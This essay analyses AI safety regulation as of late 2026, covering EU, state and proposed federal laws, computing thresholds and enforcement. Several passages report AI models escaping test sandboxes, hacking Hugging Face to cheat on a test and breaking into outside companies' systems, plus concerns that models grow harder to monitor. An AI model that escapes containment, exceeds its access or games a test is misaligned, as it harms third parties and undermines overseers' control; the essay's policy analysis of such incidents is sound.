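The model fits part of the AI debate, because developers collect only some of the benefit from their AI systems and courts have little experience judging whether a developer was careful. But a careless developer whose system contributed to a catastrophe would do more harm than good, so on this reasoning a safety certificate should not give it complete immunity. *What Should Be Done* suggests legal protection as one possible reward for developers that pass an outside audit.

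The essay also describes uncertainty caused by officials rather than courts. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest model, Fable, from public use, and did not let it return until July. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. According to the essay, neither the developers nor the officials knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. With a published standard, even a strict one, developers would at least know what to spend money on.

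### Do large AI developers want rules that only they can afford?

Critics accuse the leading AI developers of doing what the Chicago meatpackers did. The November 2026 statement against Anthropic included the charge that it had lobbied for rules that suited itself. Hyperdimensional reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all expressed support for the general idea of government-approved private auditors. It also proposes basing the first standards on those companies' safety frameworks. Such standards would suit the companies' existing methods, and a newcomer with a different approach might have to adopt those methods or explain its own to auditors trained on them. But nobody outside these companies yet knows enough to write a much better standard.

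The charge that companies wanted California's law to keep out competitors rests so far on motive and historical precedent. The law is little more than a year old, and there is much less evidence that it has kept anyone out of the market than there is for Europe's privacy law. Its design also weakens the charge, because start-ups are exempt from most of the demanding duties, while the accused companies have to comply. Developers just over the revenue limit have the best grounds for complaint, because they have the same duties as much richer competitors.

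The meatpackers' history suggests looking at which versions of a rule a company supports. The packers accepted inspection once taxpayers were paying for it and it covered their smaller rivals. An AI developer that supports audits but opposes a levy to pay for them, or that wants start-ups included, would be doing the same. Support for a rule that mainly burdens the company itself is harder to explain as an attempt to hurt its rivals, though the company may still hope to avoid a stricter one.

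Large companies also have reason to prefer one national law to many state laws. Around 1900, a director of a Chicago wholesale firm complained to the Senate that his business needed a lawyer for each state to keep up with different food laws. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, makes the same complaint about AI and counts more than 1,500 pending proposals across the United States. Frazier and Thierer want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, test and launch leading models. A single law would save small firms money too, since each extra set of rules adds a fixed cost. But if Congress overrides state laws without passing its own standard, companies would save money, but the public would lose the protection those laws provide.

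### The cost of delay, and the case of open models

Delay may be especially expensive for AI developers. Hyperdimensional argues that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. This is plausible, but the essay gives no figures for any model.

The loss also depends on whether rivals have to wait. Suppose a model earns $100 million a week for 20 weeks, until a competitor releases a better one. If a safety review delays only the first model by four weeks, its developer loses $400 million. If the review also delays the competitor by four weeks, the first developer still gets its 20 weeks of revenue, but later. A uniform review is therefore much cheaper for developers than one that delays only some companies. It still makes customers wait, and foreign developers outside the rule could use the time to catch up.

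Limiting a model to selected companies has further disadvantages. The essay argues that developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, and that giving the best models only to already powerful organisations is itself dangerous. However, a limited release lets a developer find some faults while fewer people can exploit them.

Rules could affect open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, more than closed ones. A duty to publish a safety framework costs an open developer about as much as a closed one. But a developer can't monitor or cut off users who run its model on their own computers, and it can't withdraw a model that people have already copied. A law that required monitoring, cutoffs or withdrawal would in practice ban open release of the models it covered.

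A ban on releasing open models would help companies that sell access to closed ones, because a free model is a substitute for theirs, as margarine was for butter. It could also have a sound safety purpose, since an open release can't be undone. Both claims follow from how open models work, but we can't infer from them how many open developers a particular rule would stop or how much harm it would prevent.

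### Did slow rules for driverless cars cost lives?

Some opponents of strict AI rules argue that caution has already led to deaths on the roads. Frazier and Thierer describe an "invisible graveyard" of people who died because society was too slow to accept a safer technology. They note that more than 278,000 people died in American road crashes from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills in 2017 that would have made it easier to sell driverless cars. They concede that the bills would not have prevented all these deaths, but say earlier and wider use of driverless cars would have saved many lives.

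The number of road deaths is accurate, but it doesn't measure how many deaths the delay caused. Estimating that would require knowing how much these cars would have been driven and how much safer they would have been, and Frazier and Thierer don't estimate either. If the cars had 80% fewer deaths per mile, they would have saved about 2,200 lives over the seven years by covering 1% of the distance Americans drove, or about 220 by covering 0.1%. The number of cars on the road would also have depended on how soon companies could make them reliable and affordable.

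Their example is also an odd argument against binding rules in general. The bills they wanted would have created a federal framework for judging the safety of driverless cars and overridden some state laws. They complain that Congress left companies without clear national rules, which is closer to Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for regulation than to Stigler's argument against it.

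## What does the law already require of AI developers?

No American statute authorizes binding federal safety standards for AI, as the 1966 act did for cars. As of December 2026, companies that build the most capable AI models must follow one European regulation and a few state laws, and the federal government has intervened without a safety statute. The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of these laws, and regulators have been able to investigate and fine model developers under it since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

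| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and of others that the Commission designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
| What must they do? | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, test and secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report incidents | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports |
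| Who judges whether it is enough? | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Mostly the developer; the Attorney General can sue if it breaks its framework | Mostly the developer, but a state department can write further rules |
| Who can stop a model? | The Commission, within the EU | No official, under this act | No official, under this act |
| What is the maximum fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

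### The duties

The AI Act's main rules for developers concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are, roughly, those capable enough to harm public health, safety or basic rights on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and protect it from theft.

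The act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act, and others must show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

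A company that accepts the safety chapter has to write a framework covering four dangers: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It also has to send the Commission a report on each model and, in most cases, let outside evaluators test the model.

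California's SB 53 also requires the developer to write its own framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it will address that risk, how it protects the model's weights, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must review the framework every year. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

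Some of these duties, such as the reporting deadlines, are the same for every large developer, but each developer sets out its own precautions in its framework. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and a rival promises only to consider such tests. If both skip the tests, California can sue only the first developer.

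New York follows the same model but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires. An audit should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework unnoticed. It does much less about a weak framework, because an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will pass any company that follows it, even if it requires little.

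California's September 2026 law on synthetic DNA, AB 1864, binds the companies that make the DNA but not the AI developers whose models might help a customer misuse it.

### The postponed rules for high-risk uses

The AI Act also regulates particular uses of AI, whatever model they run on. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists uses it treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and running safety equipment in transport networks. Companies that sell such systems will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and show before sale that they comply.

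These rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until the technical standards that companies would use to comply were ready. The final amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU laws regulate. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026).

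The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models, the act's bans on uses such as social scoring, or the rule that chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine. The Omnibus also added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

### Who decides whether a framework is good enough?

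The European Commission has a power over AI developers similar to that of a federal meat inspector, who can reject a plant's food-safety plan as inadequate. It begins by asking for documents. If these don't settle the matter, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and the developer must give them access, including to source code on request. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these steps as designed to escalate.

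As a last step, *Article 93*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, allows the Commission to ask a developer to meet its obligations or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses any of these requests can be fined.

Before making a request, the AI Office may open talks with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This could be faster than writing a new rule for everyone, but it would not bind the developer's rivals.

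No California official has comparable authority. The Attorney General can argue in court that a developer violated its own framework or left out a topic the act requires, but not that the framework accepts too much risk.

European officials can judge a framework only if enough of them understand it. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, estimated that about 35 people work on enforcement, while Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36. The estimates differ partly because it isn't clear which teams to count. By any of these counts, the group is small to question companies that each have thousands of employees and know their own models far better. The Commission has asked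 for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A panel of 60 independent scientists can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, and employees of AI companies can report violations to it confidentially. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announces that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, will advise the office on testing models.

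### The first four months of European enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal questions to more than 30 developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The questions covered how companies secure their models, whether they allow outsiders to test them, and how they monitor the models after release.

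By then the office already had incidents to ask about. In July two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software. They reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. In separate tests, an Anthropic model had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations.

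Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to an October Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

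At least one company, OpenAI, seems to have missed a clear duty. In May its models escaped from another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI never filed the report the act requires. The Commission could not fine anyone in May, but a late or missing report is easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment, so this would be a natural first case.

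In an open letter in late November, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the Commission to go beyond asking questions and use its full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

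Four months without a fine doesn't yet show that the Commission is unwilling to use its powers. Its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, also began with questions and formal investigations, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Draft rules published in October would give the Commission up to five years to impose a fine under the AI Act. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would give the Commission time to investigate carefully, but a model is usually obsolete long before five years have passed.

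Fining an American company also creates political problems for the EU. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

### Does the law cover a model that is still being tested?

The summer's incidents exposed uncertainty about what the AI Act covers. The act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no power over a model's escape during a test, even if the model then attacks a real company.

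The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act uses to mean planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory. A model that is breaking into Hugging Face is acting outside the laboratory, but nobody planned that as a trial. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He describes the act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company starts selling something.

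The Commission has the better argument on policy. A chemical company can't excuse an explosion by saying it hadn't started selling the chemical, and an AI model can do damage over the internet before it has any customers. The Commission's legal argument is weaker, because the strongest remedies don't suit a model that was never on the European market. Withdrawing such a model from the market achieves nothing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a company can always reply that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He suggests requiring developers to cut off a model's internet access until they have fixed the problem.

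California's law is clearer about unreleased models. A large developer's framework must cover the dangers of using its frontier models inside the company, including the danger that a model evades human oversight. The developer normally sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these dangers every three months.

But California defines the incidents that developers must report more narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could probably argue that California did not require it to report the attack. Under Europe's code of practice, developers must report a serious cybersecurity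 breach involving their model within five days.

### How Washington stopped two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. This was the fastest government intervention against a frontier model that year, even though the US had no federal AI safety statute.

Congress authorized export controls mainly to keep sensitive technology from rival countries. These controls can require a company to get a licence before it supplies technology to foreigners, including foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that sells access online can't easily tell which users are foreign, which may be why export controls cut off Americans' access to the models too.

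An executive order issued the same month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. But a developer that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's models has a strong reason to volunteer. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

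If so, it lacks most of what makes licensing work elsewhere. A drug company knows which trials the FDA expects, and a reactor company can read the NRC's rules. AI developers have no published test that a model must pass, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government can therefore bind a developer without a standard. That may be useful in an emergency, when officials learn of a danger that no rule covers. But outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

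Under European law, the Commission's powers and procedures are public, and a developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. But a model could be on sale for months while the AI Office asks for documents, evaluates the model and talks to the developer.

### When a fine is worth paying

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models whether they break the act's rules, withhold information, give misleading answers, refuse access to a model, or ignore a request for changes. A company therefore can't save money by hiding a serious violation and paying a small fine for the concealment. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for withholding information or access, but the text of the article makes no such distinction.

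For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The court can then cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it.

The American fines are much smaller. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to cover California's $1 million fine in about 13 minutes, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation in about 40 minutes. But fines for several violations can add up, and a public lawsuit could frighten customers and investors more than the fine would.

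The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone beyond fines by prohibiting large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard is vague, but it would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous even if the developer's own framework allowed its release. Later amendments, which brought the act closer to California's, removed the prohibition.

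### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations have to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor for safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a developer to correct a violation, but it has little financial leverage over developers. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

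China requires something close to prior approval. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The authorities can later order it to suspend the service. Under a technical standard, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. It must also refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

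The Chinese rules set performance standards with numerical requirements that the company did not choose, which no Western AI law yet does for frontier models. But they mostly test the content of a model's answers, including whether the government finds it politically acceptable, so a model could pass while being very good at hacking. Like the EU's act, the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

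### What a computing threshold misses

Most of these laws use the computing power needed to train a model to decide whether it is dangerous enough to regulate. Developers can estimate this before training starts, and it used to be a fair guide to what a model could do. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order President Biden issued in October 2023. It was higher than outside estimates of the computing power used to train any model then in use, so it was meant to cover the next generation.

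Much of the next generation of models used less computing power than expected. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms.

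California's law still seems to apply to Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold brings a company under it, and Kaplan's "most" implies that Anthropic has trained some. But the duties mainly concern frontier models. If a company trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then a more capable one with 8 × 10²⁵, it has to publish a risk summary for the first but apparently not for the second. A competitor that never trains a model above the threshold has no duties under the act, however capable its models are.

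California also counts fine-tuning toward the limit, so a developer can't avoid it by training a model to just below the limit and finishing its training separately. But the law treats a new model trained more efficiently from the start as a smaller model.

Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers many of the models that California's misses. It will also become outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 10²⁵, Europe's threshold, in just over two years. If it falls by five-sixths each year, that will happen in about 15 months.

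The AI Act allows for this because the threshold in *Article 51* (European Commission) is only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It can also change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. Both options need people who can recognise a dangerous model early. Lowering the threshold would also give the same small team many more developers to supervise, most of them harmless. Touzet argues that the team should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

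Any computing threshold also depends on figures that only the developer has. Kaplan writes that public estimates of how much computing Anthropic used have typically been too high. A regulator relying on those estimates would have thought some models were covered when they were not, and estimates for another company could be too low. This supports the open letter's request that the EU learn to check developers' declarations.

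California can correct its threshold only by passing another law. Its Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer".

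## Should governments set the safety bar for AI developers, and could they?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered the systems of real companies during tests. Two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported four more break-ins by its own models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

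Existing rules did little more than prompt questions after these break-ins. The European Commission asked for explanations, and California's law probably did not require a report, because there were no known injuries. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who break into computers intentionally, so it is a poor fit for a developer whose model did so unexpectedly. A victim could sue for negligence, but courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss.

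Requiring approval before sale would not have helped either, because approval comes too late if a model does its damage in testing. A rule requiring developers to isolate such tests from the internet, and to have an outsider check the isolation, might have prevented the Anthropic incidents. The rule would not have required anyone to decide how dangerous the models were.

### The FRONTIER Act

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, House members introduced two bipartisan bills. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a model that might cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

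The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who began working on it before the incident. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts them into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

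| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

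A company has to reach both amounts to enter a tier, so a company that spent $15 billion of investors' money on training before selling anything would have only the lightest duties.

The incident rule in the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is broader than California's. It covers any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not someone is hurt. The rule would probably have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, provided the models were above the computing threshold.

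A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and license private organisations as verifiers. To get a licence, a verifier would have to propose tests and methods that the Under Secretary found adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict. But developers would still hire their own verifiers, and in Gujarat the threat of losing a licence did not stop auditors from filing false reports for the factories that hired them.

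The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer refused to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk, preventing $5 billion of expected harm a year. Britain's offshore safety rules would require such a safeguard, because it would cost little compared with the harm it prevents. FRONTIER's benchmark also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people at risk are not the ones who benefit.

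The result also depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the true chance of disaster is 10% instead of 1%, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. No current test can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day for each violation.

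Under FRONTIER, the government would have to justify an order stopping a model, and justify it again every 90 days, whereas a drug company has to show that its own product is safe. Such orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, so they could no longer use export controls for that purpose. Developers would get a published procedure and a hearing, which Anthropic lacked when the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models in June.

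The July text has a serious flaw in its computing threshold. The Under Secretary must consider improvements in algorithms when reviewing the threshold but can only raise it, even though it would need to fall as algorithms improve.

Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of the three main bills in Congress, with "no binding federal safety standards". Developers would still have an enforceable duty to write a plan and follow it, but the government would not set how safe a model must be.

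### Proposals that give the government more power

Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could also block the release of certain models, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a company is taking reasonable steps.

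The duty of care resembles negligence law, except that officials could enforce it before harm occurs. The duty could adapt as knowledge improves, but officials would have to decide what is reasonable in a field with few settled practices. In mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the tests.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write safety standards, with continuous testing by the government and outside groups. An aide told Roll Call that testing whether AI could help with nuclear or biological weapons may need national security experts, while private testers may be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in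 AI safety framework*, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in early December, would go further and require a licence before release. Like FRONTIER, it relies on private verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test each model against government standards before the developer used it internally or released it. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would help victims of break-ins like those in the summer.

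The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to regulate the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make developers limit how fast their models' abilities grow or the inputs used to build them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, developers may have replaced their leading models several times.

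An older Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request, and those that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the options for that system include licensing and nationalisation.

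The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would also cover existing systems. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

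| Proposal | Who sets the safety bar? | Who tests the models? | When could the government stop one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly developers and verifiers, within federal minimums | Licensed verifiers | In an emergency |
| Senate talks | Developers, under a general duty of care | Undecided in September | When it judges a release unsafe |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Private verifiers | Before release, by refusing a licence |
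| SAFE AI Act | A federal regulator | Government evaluators | Before internal use or release, and in an emergency |
| Superintelligence ban | Congress | No test would permit a banned system | Always, for banned systems |

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. President Trump could veto whatever passes.

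### What developers and campaigners want

OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026) said that requirements should depend on a model's abilities and apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. He also wants the law to require developers to notify an organisation promptly if a model breaches its security and gains access to protected systems. OpenAI supports state laws until Congress acts. Its request doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, but the proposal would at least spare small companies the cost of complying.

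OpenAI's June plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), proposed building federal rules on the state laws and making CAISI the main federal institution for AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, replied that the plan's most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist, including ways of testing for severe risks. The plan lists duties but does not specify what has to come first.

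Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model that risked 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion of damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A new power can have that effect if it replaces broader ones. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

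Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, instead asked the Senate in September for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", sets binding standards. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. They didn't specify what the standards should require or how anyone would measure compliance.

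### A floor or a ceiling?

Suppose Congress requires an annual audit of each large AI developer, and Illinois wants one every six months. Illinois can require the extra audit if the federal law is a floor, but if it is a ceiling, it overrides the Illinois rule.

Federal car-safety law mostly stops states from setting stricter standards, while federal emissions law lets California set stricter ones with a waiver from the EPA. Both approaches have worked for decades, though the dispute over California's cancelled waivers shows how much its exception depends on the federal government.

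The argument for a ceiling is stronger for rules on training AI models than for many other state laws. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for every state. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating frontier model development, including training, evaluation and release. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the aim was to avoid fragmented rules.

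The override was also part of a political bargain. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override, and that Trahan agreed to work with him after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that their July bill narrowed the override to transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would still have blocked the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

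In September, the Senate negotiators were still planning to override stronger state laws, but by December none of the three main bills did so. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants it to let Utah set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

A ceiling does little harm if the federal standard is strict and stays up to date. If the standard is weak, or an agency takes ten years to write it, the public loses the state protections and gets little in return. Congress could reduce that danger by overriding a state rule only once an equivalent federal standard is in force. Even then, a new administration can suspend a standard that its predecessor adopted, as happened with the airbag rule.

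### How far are cars and aircraft a guide?

Car regulators could measure harm by counting deaths and injuries, and they could set physical limits on many of the causes, such as grams of leaked fuel. AI has no comparable scale, but *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one modelled on the categories for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Within six months, federal agencies would publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards required at each level. But the Department of Energy can sort nuclear sites largely by how much radioactive material they hold. Computing power was supposed to play that role for AI, and it is becoming a less reliable guide to hazard each year.

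There are also few accidents to learn from. Kahane could estimate the benefit of airbags because thousands of people died each year in cars with and without them. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 26%. Aviation safety relies heavily on near misses because accidents are rare, and the break-ins of 2026 are the AI equivalent of near misses. Studying them can show how safeguards fail, but not how often a failure would become a catastrophe.

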